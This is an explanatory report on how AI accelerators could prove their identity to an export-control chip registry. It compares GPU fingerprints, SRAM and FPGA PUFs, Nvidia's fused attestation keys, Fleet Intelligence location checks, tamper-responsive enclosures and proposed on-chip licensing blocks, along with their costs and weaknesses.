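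Thread races may be harder to model than the circuits in those PUFs. An arbiter PUF follows a simple formula with about 64 unknown numbers, while a race in an H200 involves more than a hundred processing units and the network that connects them to memory. Tee and Happel don't know a formula for the race, since they improved their program by trial and error without a detailed understanding of Nvidia's chips. But the result of the race could still be simple. If the order depended mostly on which processing units Nvidia had switched off, for example, the fingerprint would contain much less information than its length suggests. Tee and Happel say that proprietary knowledge of the GPU's inner workings would greatly help anyone testing the scheme, so its security is hard for outsiders to judge.

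They propose to stay ahead of attackers by developing many fingerprinting programs, so that someone who had defeated all the known ones could still face an unfamiliar one in the next check. This would make cheating harder, but the server can only use a program whose results it has already recorded for that chip. The registrar would therefore have to write the secret programs before the sale and run them all at the factory. A program written later, in response to a new attack, would be useless for chips already in the field unless an inspector visited and registered them again.

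### How these results compare with other software PUFs

Li and Merchant surveyed 37 software PUFs. G-PUF is the only one on a GPU, and most of the others use the memory of small devices. The survey is about protecting AI models on such devices rather than registering data-centre chips, but its criticisms also apply to the GPU studies.

Results are hard to compare because researchers don't measure the same things. Most report some form of bit error rate and between-chip distance, but some give the average and others the worst case, and Li and Merchant had to recalculate many figures to compare them. Between-chip distance can also mislead. Suppose a PUF has 10,000 positions, of which 100 produce errors on each chip. Two chips whose errors never coincide differ in 200 positions, a distance of only 2 percent, which looks poor even though the fingerprints have no errors in common. For such cases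 Li and Merchant prefer Jaccard similarity, the number of error positions the chips share divided by the number that appear on either. Here it is zero, the ideal value.

The GPU results are also hard to compare. Van Aubel and colleagues counted differing bits, while Laor and Oren, Hohentanner and colleagues, and Tee and Happel reported the share of devices they identified correctly. That share depends on how many devices are in the pool, so identifying 70 percent of 500 devices may be a better result than identifying 98.8 percent of 24. The published figures don't show which method would do better on the same chips.

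The survey also finds that only four of the 37 studies estimate how much unpredictability is left after error correction or how much the helper data reveals. It recommends testing fingerprints across many devices, operating conditions and stages of ageing, and against attacks that use machine learning or repeated measurements. No GPU fingerprint has publicly undergone all of these tests.

The main criticism for a chip registry is that a software PUF depends on whoever controls the software that configures the hardware and collects the response. Li and Merchant warn that an attacker who controls the operating system, firmware or driver may be able to query the PUF repeatedly, change the voltage or timing, replay old responses, or tamper with the enrolment data. They ask researchers to state which of these powers they assume the attacker has.

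An accelerator's owner normally has most of these powers. Fresh seeds protect Tee and Happel's scheme against replayed responses, and the owner can't access a record kept on the registry's own servers. Neither measure stops the owner from querying the chip without limit or changing its clock speed, and these two powers bear on the requirements about simulation and timing. Software that the owner couldn't alter would remove some of the owner's powers. But a remote server would need attestation to know that such software was running, and attestation relies on the embedded key that the fingerprint was supposed to replace.

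## Secret keys derived from fingerprints in commercial chips

Tee and Happel want an accelerator to send its fingerprint to a server. Commercial PUFs instead keep the fingerprint inside the chip, which uses it to regenerate a secret key every time it starts. The chip never stores the key, so a thief who opens it with the power off finds no key to read.

Synopsys, an American company that licenses ready-made circuit designs to chipmakers, is one of the main suppliers. In March 2024, as Dahad (2024) reported in *Synopsys Adds AI-Driven Tools, Acquires PUF Security Firm*, it bought Intrinsic ID, whose staff took part in several of the reliability studies of SRAM. A few months later Synopsys counted hundreds of millions of devices with its SRAM PUF. In the company article *Industry's First Certified Automotive-Grade PUF*, Neustadter, Schrijen and Simons (2026) put the number above 1.5 billion.

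### From a noisy reading to a signature

A chip with such a PUF identifies itself in four steps:

1. As the power comes on, the PUF circuit reads a block of SRAM that no software has written to yet.
2. It corrects the reading with the helper data and compresses the result into a *root key*.
3. It derives separate keys from the root key for separate jobs, such as encrypting files or signing messages.
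4. It signs an inspector's random number with a key whose public counterpart the registry holds.

The registry needs the public key only once, at enrolment. The chip can send it in a certificate signing request, a request for the manufacturer to certify the key. Synopsys' *Ensuring IoT Security* lists these requests as an option in a software version of the product, alongside signing. After enrolment, an inspector checks the key the same way as a fused key.

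The chip generates its own root secret, so nobody has to create a key elsewhere and load it in at the factory. This would help a registry, because there would be no outside list of private keys to steal.

Synopsys derives a 256-bit key from as little as one kilobyte of SRAM, and says the method works even if 25 percent of the cells read wrongly. Together, these claims require memory whose cells are quite unpredictable. At a 25 percent error rate, even a perfect code could store only about 1,546 bits in the 8,192 cells, so the helper data could reveal up to 6,646 bits. For 256 bits to stay secret in the worst case, the memory would need about 0.84 unpredictable bits per cell. A cell with a 56 percent bias toward one value, which Masoumian and colleagues found in striped FinFET memory, has roughly that much. Real codes are less efficient than a perfect one, so such a chip would need more than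 a kilobyte, or a way to remove the bias first. Neustadter and colleagues say the Synopsys product removes it.

### What the vendor promises

Synopsys says its PUF works from −55 to 150 °C and with a supply voltage up to 20 percent above or below normal. It says it has qualified the PUF on manufacturing processes from 0.35 micrometres down to 5 nm, and gives a lifetime of more than 25 years. It also reports that, on average, fewer than one key reconstruction in a trillion fails, and fewer than one in a billion when 25 percent of the cells are wrong.

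If a million accelerators restarted once a day for ten years, they would regenerate their keys about 3.65 billion times. A failure rate of one in a billion would produce about four failures, and a rate of one in a trillion would almost certainly produce none. These averages are less reassuring about ageing, because a chip whose memory has drifted beyond the limit will probably fail at every restart. The 25 percent limit leaves a fair margin over the 17.5 percent that Masoumian and colleagues simulated for three years of ageing without countermeasures. Synopsys also uses an anti-ageing technique, for which it cites Maes and van der Leest's work on storing the inverse of the fingerprint.

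Some of Synopsys's sales claims go further than the evidence. The company writes that the variations behind the fingerprint don't change after manufacture, but ageing tests that its own employees worked on contradict this. It also writes that a cell's preference doesn't depend on where it sits on the chip, which the stripes contradict.

Neustadter and colleagues list certifications under PSA Certified (Level 3), SESIP (Level 3) and Common Criteria (EAL6+), schemes in which outside laboratories evaluate a product's security. Synopsys describes the PSA certificate as covering a component, so it would not cover a whole accelerator built around the PUF. Synopsys reports that security laboratories and customers attacked the PUF with electron microscopes, lasers, ion beams and probes and found no weakness, but it doesn't name the laboratories or describe the attacks. The Berlin team's successful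 attacks were on unprotected PUFs in old microcontrollers, so they don't contradict Synopsys's claim.

### Testing to ISO/IEC 20897

Buyers can compare such claims more easily if every vendor runs the same tests. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a two-part standard for PUFs, ISO/IEC 20897. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2020) sets six requirements. Three are steadiness (a low bit error rate), randomness (unpredictable responses) and uniqueness (a between-chip distance near half). The other three concern attackers: tamper-resistance, mathematical unclonability (nobody can predict the responses with a model) and physical unclonability (nobody can build a second device that gives the same responses).

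The second part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), pairs each requirement with a test. The tester inspects the PUF's design and compares statistics from one or many PUFs with set thresholds. The annexes on individual tests cover steadiness, randomness and uniqueness, but none is devoted to the three requirements about resisting attackers. According to both parts, not every requirement can be measured.

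The standard also leaves the buyer to choose the requirements and the vendor to test its own product and report the results. Bruneau, Danger and colleagues (2019) say in *Development of the Unified Security Requirements of PUFs During the Standardization Process* that the main motive for the project was to structure and expand the PUF market. A registrar could still use the standard by setting strict thresholds and paying an independent laboratory to run the tests.

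Synopsys tested its own PUF and reports good results on five of the six requirements. It doesn't list the sixth, mathematical unclonability. This may be reasonable, because the company's conclusion covers only key generation, which gives modelling attacks no examples to work from. The standard treats device identification and device authentication, the uses that matter most to a registry, as separate from key generation. Synopsys provides the full test report only on request. ISO/IEC lists the first part of the standard as "to be revised", and ISO has registered work on a second edition.

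### Programmable chips from AMD and Intel

AMD and Intel have built PUFs into their FPGAs. An FPGA loads its circuit design from a file every time it starts. Customers encrypt that file to keep competitors from copying it, so the FPGA needs the decryption key at each start.

AMD's *Black/PUF Keys* (2024) describes a method in which the PUF generates a key used only to encrypt the customer's key. The FPGA can keep the encrypted key, which AMD calls a *black key*, in fuses or in its start-up file, since nobody can use it without the PUF. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC PUF Helper Data* (2022) gives the size of the helper data for that family as 1,544 bytes. AMD says the PUF re-creates its key over the part's full guaranteed temperature and voltage range for the life of the part. The helper data and the black key differ from board to board, so a start-up file made for one board won't work on another,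 according to AMD's *Using the PUF* (2025).

The required conditions vary even among one company's chips. For Versal, another AMD family, AMD's *Black Key* (2021) lists the PUF as supported only when the relevant part of the chip runs at a nominal 0.70 volts.

Intel's PUF comes from Intrinsic ID. On Agilex FPGAs, the customer enrols the PUF, encrypts the key with it, and writes the encrypted key and helper data to an external flash memory chip, according to Intel's *Intrinsic ID PUF AES Root Key Provisioning*. The customer also needs a separate licence from Intrinsic ID. Intel's design guide *AN 886* tells customers to leave 64 kilobytes free for the helper data, about 42 times the size of AMD's helper data.

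These products protect customers from thieves and competitors, but a chip registry has to guard against the customers themselves. The customer chooses the key that the PUF encrypts, so a copy exists outside the chip, and the customer could load the same key into many boards. A registry would need the version in which the chip generates its signing key internally and never releases it.

A tracking scheme would also have to control enrolment. AMD's *XilSKey_Puf_Registration* (2022) documents a software function that enrols the PUF and generates a new key. If the owner of an accelerator could run a similar function, they could replace the chip's registered identity with a new one. This wouldn't let them imitate another chip, but the accelerator would no longer match its record. The manufacturer could prevent this by locking enrolment before the chip leaves the factory.

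### Weak points in the helper data and during use

Helper data does not need to be secret, and Synopsys says its version reveals nothing about the key. This is true only if the memory contains enough unpredictable bits to make up for those the error correction reveals. ISO/IEC warns that processing responses can leak entropy and needs careful analysis.

Altered helper data is a different problem. An attacker who can change the data and then watch how the chip behaves may learn something about the secret. Vendors have three replies:

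- Synopsys says that any change, malicious or not, prevents the chip from reconstructing the key.
- AMD requires a digital signature check on the start-up file whenever a customer uses the PUF, so the chip should reject a file that somebody has changed.
- Rambus, another chip-security company, encrypts the helper data. The chip then needs a key before the PUF has produced one, so some other secret has to come from somewhere.

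If, as in the first reply, any change to the helper data stops the key from working, an owner who damages the data can make a genuine accelerator unable to identify itself, and the registry couldn't easily tell this from a fault. A backup copy held by the manufacturer would solve this problem, since Synopsys says the data isn't sensitive and works only on the chip that produced it. With AMD's method, the manufacturer would have to sign an accelerator's file, because an owner who could sign it could also approve altered data.

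The other weakness is that a chip can leak information about the key while using it. A working circuit gives off signals called *side channels*, such as electromagnetic radiation and changes in power consumption, that can depend on the data it is handling. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi cite Casado-Galán and colleagues, who analysed electromagnetic leakage from ring oscillator PUFs, identified its main sources and proposed hardware changes. The changes reduced the leakage but needed a moderate amount of extra chip area, which matters less on a large accelerator than on a sensor.

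For SRAM PUFs, Neustadter and colleagues say the Synopsys design includes countermeasures against side channels and induced faults. Synopsys says side-channel tests have not revealed any leak of sensitive information. Both statements concern the PUF circuit, but other parts of the chip encrypt and sign with the keys it produces, and those parts need their own protection. According to *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*, the same problem arises in systems that combine several security components, because leakage in the path that derives and uses a key can bypass sound components earlier in the chain.

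### A known key is an ordinary key

Plaga and Koob, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, define a PUF as a device whose output changes with its input in *A formal definition and a new security mechanism of physical unclonable functions* (2012). By this definition, a circuit that only ever produces one key is not a PUF. It better fits a closely related concept that they call a *physically obfuscated key*.

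Someone who learns a few of a good strong PUF's responses still has to predict the rest, but a circuit that always regenerates the same key has only one secret. Anyone who learns that key can compute valid signatures on a laptop without having to copy the chip's transistors, which is still hard. A registry's inspector sees only the signature, so they can't tell whether the chip produced it.

An attacker has to work on a live chip to extract a PUF-derived key, which is an advantage over fuses. This helps most when the chip is in transit or storage. An accelerator in a data centre runs nearly all the time, and its owner can switch it on at will, so the difficulty of extracting the secret depends on the countermeasures around the key. A chipmaker could add many of these to a fused key as well.

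Bertrand Cambou of High Entropy Security, which develops chip fingerprinting, told a conference that attackers can sometimes replicate or approximate SRAM PUFs, according to SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026). Cambou proposes a different safeguard, a "liveness" test in which AI models measure a chip repeatedly and look for the natural noise and drift of real hardware. The trade association's summary gives no test results. Products on the market correct the noise and keep the raw fingerprint secret, so an inspector could not run the test on them.

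### Do AI accelerators use PUFs?

As of December 2026, no maker of data-centre AI accelerators appears to have said publicly that its accelerators use a PUF. dotmagazine (2026) describes the identity of Nvidia's H100 as burned into the silicon during manufacture, and says that Google's TPU v5p relies on a separate security chip called Titan. Nvidia researchers have published a PUF circuit, the 5 nm design by Kudva and colleagues, but this does not show that Nvidia uses it in a product. AMD documents PUFs in its FPGAs and Versal chips, which are separate from its Instinct data-centre GPUs.

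The closest named example is a *data processing unit*, a chip that takes over networking and storage work from a server's main processor. Data Center Knowledge (2021) reported that the start-up Fungible used a PUF in its data processing unit, partly to protect against attackers who swap hardware in the data centre or along the supply chain. A PUF would serve much the same purpose in a chip registry.

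Accelerator makers could adopt PUFs without designing their own. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open design for the security block inside data-centre chips, and Synopsys offers its PUF as a source of secrets for it. Synopsys also sells a software version that chipmakers can add to existing products through a firmware update, if the chip has some SRAM that nothing has written to at start-up. An accelerator that a customer already has would then have to enrol while the customer held it, and the registry's only evidence that the right chip had enrolled would be the chip's existing key. Synopsys says that some data-centre chips already contain its PUF but doesn't name them, so an accelerator could be among them.

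## The keys built into Nvidia's data-centre accelerators

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs contain a secret key for proving their identity. Nvidia added it for *confidential computing*, a feature that lets customers process private data on a rented machine without letting the operator read or change it. Before sending private data, the customer's software requests evidence that the GPU is genuine and is running unaltered firmware. A registry could request the same evidence to identify the chip.

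The feature is available on Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, and on the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200.

### From the fused key to a signed report

A signing key has two halves. The chip signs with the private half, and anyone with the public half can check a signature but can't produce one. Nertney (2023), in the Nvidia white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that the company burns a different private key, the *identity key*, into the fuses of every H100. Nvidia keeps the public half and destroys all other copies of the private half during manufacturing.

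The verifier also has to know that the public half belongs to a real Nvidia chip. This is shown by a *certificate*, a signed statement linking a public key to its holder. Nvidia's root key signs an intermediate certificate, and the key named there signs the certificate for the chip's identity key, though there may be more than one intermediate step. The identity key signs a certificate for an *attestation key*, which the chip regenerates at every full reset and uses to sign its reports. Anyone who trusts Nvidia's root key can check each signature from there to the report.

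A remote check works like this:

1. The verifier's software generates a random number of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU puts the random number into a report with measurements of its firmware and settings, and signs the report with its attestation key.
3. The software sends the report and the certificates to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. The service checks that the certificates lead back to Nvidia, that they are all still valid, that the signature is correct and that the random number matches.
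5. It looks up the expected measurements for that GPU model and driver version and compares them with the report.
6. It returns a signed result with an expiry time.

The service stores each random number for 24 hours and rejects any repeat from the same chip, so nobody can replay an old report. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same process for a single Blackwell GPU.

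According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the result includes the GPU's model and a unique identifier, which a registry would compare with its own record. It also reports separately on the signature, the random number, the measurements and the certificates. If Nvidia has revoked a certificate, the result gives the reason, which may be a hold. In ordinary certificate practice, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can lift. A registry could ask Nvidia to place a hold on a chip that its owner reports missing.

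According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, separate Nvidia services supply the expected measurements, verify the reports and check for revoked certificates. Intel (2026) offers its own service for verifying the H100 and B200, but that service still depends on Nvidia for the expected measurements and revocation data. Customers whose machines have no internet connection can verify reports locally, though Nertney warns that their revocation data may be out of date. A government registry would therefore need Nvidia's cooperation, or at least regular copies of its data.

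### What Fleet Intelligence verifies

Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, uses these keys. Nvidia now requires many overseas cloud companies to run it, though it was optional when announced in December 2025. It is free to owners, operators and tenants of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Customers install a small program on each server, and Nvidia has published the source code so they can see what the program collects. It reads data such as temperature, power use and errors, but can't change the server's settings.

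Once a day, or on request, the program also collects a signed report from each GPU and sends it to the Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence does this only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. It monitors Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200 but doesn't verify their signatures, even though they can sign reports. A registry that relied on it for those chips would have to trust software running on the owner's server.

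The software can also estimate a chip's location. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, summarising a Reuters report, describes a feature that does this by measuring delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. TechInformed, also citing Reuters, wrote that Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell, which has stronger attestation and security controls than earlier generations.

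Nvidia's description of the signed check doesn't mention timing, so it is unclear whether the GPU signs the timed reply itself. If the signature is collected separately, it shows only that the GPU is running somewhere, and the delay shows only how far away the host computer could be. Alpay and Alpay's location test had the same gap.

A failed check does not automatically affect the chip, so somebody would have to investigate. Nvidia told CNBC that the software has no "kill switch", according to Vietnam Star.

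### What signatures ask of a registry

To check signatures, a registry needs only each chip's identifier and public key, which it can safely share with customs agencies, allied governments and independent inspectors. The type of public key Nvidia uses is 96 bytes long, so the keys for ten million chips would take up less than a gigabyte. The registry would still need to keep its records of owners and locations confidential for commercial reasons.

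Direct fingerprints, such as those Tee and Happel propose, require a secret store of enrolled responses, which the server gradually uses up. With a built-in key, the server can run any number of checks using one public key.

Signing is also much faster than Tee and Happel's program. A signature either verifies or it doesn't, so nobody needs to choose a threshold.

Signing also simplifies the location check. The server can count the chip's signing time as travel time, which overestimates the chip's distance but still gives a valid maximum. If signing took 5 milliseconds, this would add about 500 kilometres to the maximum distance in optical fibre. Doing the same with a 2.9-second fingerprinting program would give a limit that covers the whole Earth, so the server has to rely on an assumed running time instead.

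A genuine, uncompromised GPU can still fail the other checks in an attestation. An advisory from Nvidia describes a feature that permanently switches off faulty memory channels in Hopper GPUs. This changes the measurements in the chip's report, and older drivers don't recognise the new values. A registry should therefore not use the overall pass or fail to decide a chip's identity. It could accept a valid signature as proof of which chip produced the report, and handle unexpected measurements separately.

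#### What happens after a leak

If a key leaks, Nvidia can revoke its certificate, and every verifier that checks the revocation list will then reject the key. A registry could also stop accepting a copied fingerprint by deleting its record, but it couldn't give the chip a new fingerprint, because the manufacturing differences are permanent.

Revoking a copied key takes away the genuine chip's identity as well as the impostor's. The identity key is in write-once fuses, so the chip can't replace it unless the manufacturer has built in a spare. An owner with a revoked key would need another way to prove which chip they had, such as an inspection. A PUF-derived key is easier to replace, because the chip can enrol again and generate a new one.

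Revocation also works only if somebody notices the leak. A cloud company has good reason to report stolen keys, but an owner who has extracted a key from its own chip to hide a sale does not. The registry would keep receiving valid signatures and would probably learn of the problem only from an inspection, an informant or the discovery of the original chip abroad.

### Attacks that Nvidia leaves out

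Confidential computing is a promising starting point for a registry because it already treats the machine's operator as a possible attacker. How much it protects against that operator depends on the method of attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, list the threats that Nvidia's design covers:

- attacks by software
- basic physical attacks, such as connecting a device that records traffic between the GPU and the rest of the computer
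- attacks on the cryptography
- attempts to restore older software or data, or to replay old messages

"Sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service are out of scope for Blackwell, as they were for Hopper in Nertney's 2023 paper.

These exclusions are reasonable for the product's original purpose. A customer renting a GPU from a large cloud company mainly worries about software attacks and curious technicians, and the company would risk its business if customers caught it taking chips apart. But for a registry, the likely attacker is the chip's owner. By 2026, academic researchers had shown that people with physical access can extract secret keys, including attestation keys, from some commercial processors.

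Denial of service is a problem for a registry too, since an owner can always switch off a GPU or disconnect it.

Outsiders also find the design hard to evaluate. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an academic study of confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers reconstructed how the parts fit together, tested whether data stayed protected as it moved between the processor and the GPU, and reported their security findings to Nvidia. These experiments tested the protection of customers' data, so they don't settle how well the identity key would withstand an attack by the chip's owner.

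It is also uncertain whether copies of the keys survive manufacturing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a chip generate its own keys, because this is safer than copying a key in from outside and then deleting the original. Nertney's statement that Nvidia destroys all copies implies that copies exist for a time. A registry would have to trust Nvidia and its suppliers to destroy them all, since a stolen batch of keys could compromise thousands of chips without physical access to any of them.

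### The case for using the keys now

The strongest argument for embedded keys is that they are already in the chips. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, told AI Frontiers that the key is small, sits on the silicon and is difficult to remove. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, thought Nvidia could add location checks with a firmware update without much work.

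Published cost estimates are low. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that puts the firmware update at under $1 million, and an estimate that the work could take as little as six months. The checks would need 100 to 500 servers at known locations, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about the price of 420 accelerators at $30,000 each. Transformer also mentions a demonstration on H100s that used rented cloud servers, which suggests that a registry might not have to buy its own.

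A firmware update works only on chips that receive it, and someone who has smuggled a chip has no reason to install the update. The registry could still show that the chip never answered, if it had a record of the chip.

Signatures would also expose copied labels and dummy servers. To beat the check, a smuggler would need the laboratory skills to extract the key from each missing chip that an inspector might ask about.

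### Where the holder is the adversary

The argument against relying on the keys is that the owners the registry is meant to track have the most reason to attack them. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) finds that leading chips already have many of the features needed for on-chip enforcement, but that commercial versions of these features are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It warns that companies must strengthen these features before governments rely on them for export controls.

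How much this matters depends on the owner. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a three-level scale of attackers. Those at the lowest level spend little and are very averse to discovery. "Covertly adversarial" attackers spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught, while "openly adversarial" attackers spend even more and don't care about being discovered.

The alleged Super Micro scheme, with its forged documents and dummy servers, would fit the covert level. A covert smuggler has to weigh the cost of extracting keys against the risk that an inspector opens the server and finds no accelerator inside. Signed checks combined with surprise inspections could therefore deter such a smuggler even if extraction were possible. A government that openly wanted to defeat the checks would worry less about inspections, since it could refuse them.

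Replacing the key with a fingerprint might not solve this problem, because nobody has published an adversarial test of a GPU fingerprint. Most proposals for strengthening the system therefore keep the key and make it harder to reach.

### Enclosures that react to tampering

One option is to put the accelerator, the server or the whole rack inside an enclosure that detects attempts to open it. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of protection. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A *tamper-respondent* one responds automatically, for example by deleting the key. Some commercial security modules, which are small computers that store keys for banks and other companies, already do this.

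Sensors in the enclosure's walls could measure electrical properties that change when someone cuts or moves the material. Another proposal is to broadcast radio waves inside the enclosure and detect changes in how they reflect. Both need power, so an attacker might wait until the machine is off. A backup battery would help, but it would have to last through shipping and storage.

An enclosure can avoid the need for a battery by acting as a PUF itself:

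1. Manufacturing leaves small random variations in the enclosure's material.
2. When the device starts, it measures these variations and derives a key from them.
3. The key decrypts the secrets inside, which could include the chip's identity key.
4. The sensors then switch to monitoring the enclosure, and the device deletes the derived key and the decrypted data if they detect tampering.

If someone cuts into the enclosure while the power is off, the variations change and the device can no longer derive the key. O'Gara and colleagues point out that SRAM PUFs don't protect the rest of the chip in this way. In the Berlin experiments, SRAM responses survived the removal of most of a chip's silicon, which supports this point.

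Heat is the main engineering problem. An accelerator draws hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving an easy way in. A PUF-based enclosure must also produce the same key whether cold or hot and still detect a small cut. Making it tolerate more heat could make it less sensitive to tampering.

False alarms are another obstacle. Suppose a site has 10,000 accelerators in separate enclosures, and each enclosure raises a false alarm once in 100 years on average. The site would have about 100 false alarms a year, or about two a week. If each alarm deleted a key, it could put a working accelerator out of service until an authorised technician restored it. Enclosures would also hinder ordinary repairs, because technicians couldn't open them without permission.

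### Thousands of locks on one chip

A single identity key gives an attacker a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small *security blocks* into each accelerator, spread among the circuits that do the calculations. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data, and stops performing it unless it has recently received permission:

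1. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner forwards it to an authority such as a regulator.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit, and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when it reaches zero.

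The blocks contain only public keys, so an attacker learns nothing useful by reading them. To use an unlicensed chip, the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie designed the system to resist a secret billion-dollar project to unlock more than 10,000 chips, with resistance to a hostile government as a more ambitious goal. The design is a proposal, and Petrie gives no results from a working chip.

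Petrie estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. The blocks would also complicate the chip's layout, and a flaw in them could stop legitimate customers from using their accelerators. Each round of licensing would send about 10 kilobytes of data out of the data centre, which might worry operators who keep their machines offline.

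The blocks wouldn't show a registry where a chip is or, in the main design, which chip a licence request came from. An owner could forward the random numbers from a chip in another country and receive valid licences. The authority could still limit the number of chips an owner can run and stop renewing licences after discovering a diversion. Petrie also describes a version in which the block combines its own unique number with a counter instead of generating a random number. A licence would then work only on the chip containing that block, so the authority could refuse to license a chip missing from the registry.

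In a third version, the blocks use no cryptography, to protect against flaws in the algorithms. Each block shares a 10,000-bit secret with the authority, which a PUF could supply. This requires a store of secrets, which public keys avoid. Each licence also reveals part of the block's secret. By Petrie's figures, about half would be exposed after five years of roughly monthly licences.

### Time and cost

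The published estimates suggest that stronger protection will take years longer than a firmware update:

| Measure | Stated time | Stated cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks using existing keys | As little as six months | Under $1 million for the update, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | Transformer |
| Stronger hardware security in accelerators | 18 months to 4 years | Not given | CNAS |
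| Tamper-responsive enclosures | No date, "substantial work" needed | Not given | O'Gara and colleagues |
| Thousands of security blocks | Years to design and manufacture | About 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors | Petrie |

CNAS's range is for technical work by leading companies, so it starts only when they commit to that work. Nineteen months after CNAS published the range, Nvidia's white paper still excluded sophisticated physical attacks.

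O'Gara and colleagues warn that the number of unprotected accelerators grows while designers work on such protections. They expect the extra hardware to raise the price of a leading accelerator by only a small percentage, so the delay may matter more than the price of the parts. CNAS suggests introducing the protections in stages, starting with firmware on chips bound for high-risk countries and then making the hardware tamper-evident, which may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. It also recommends a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of current AI chips. The prize could start before any redesign and would give a registry its first public evidence of how much effort it takes to break the existing keys.
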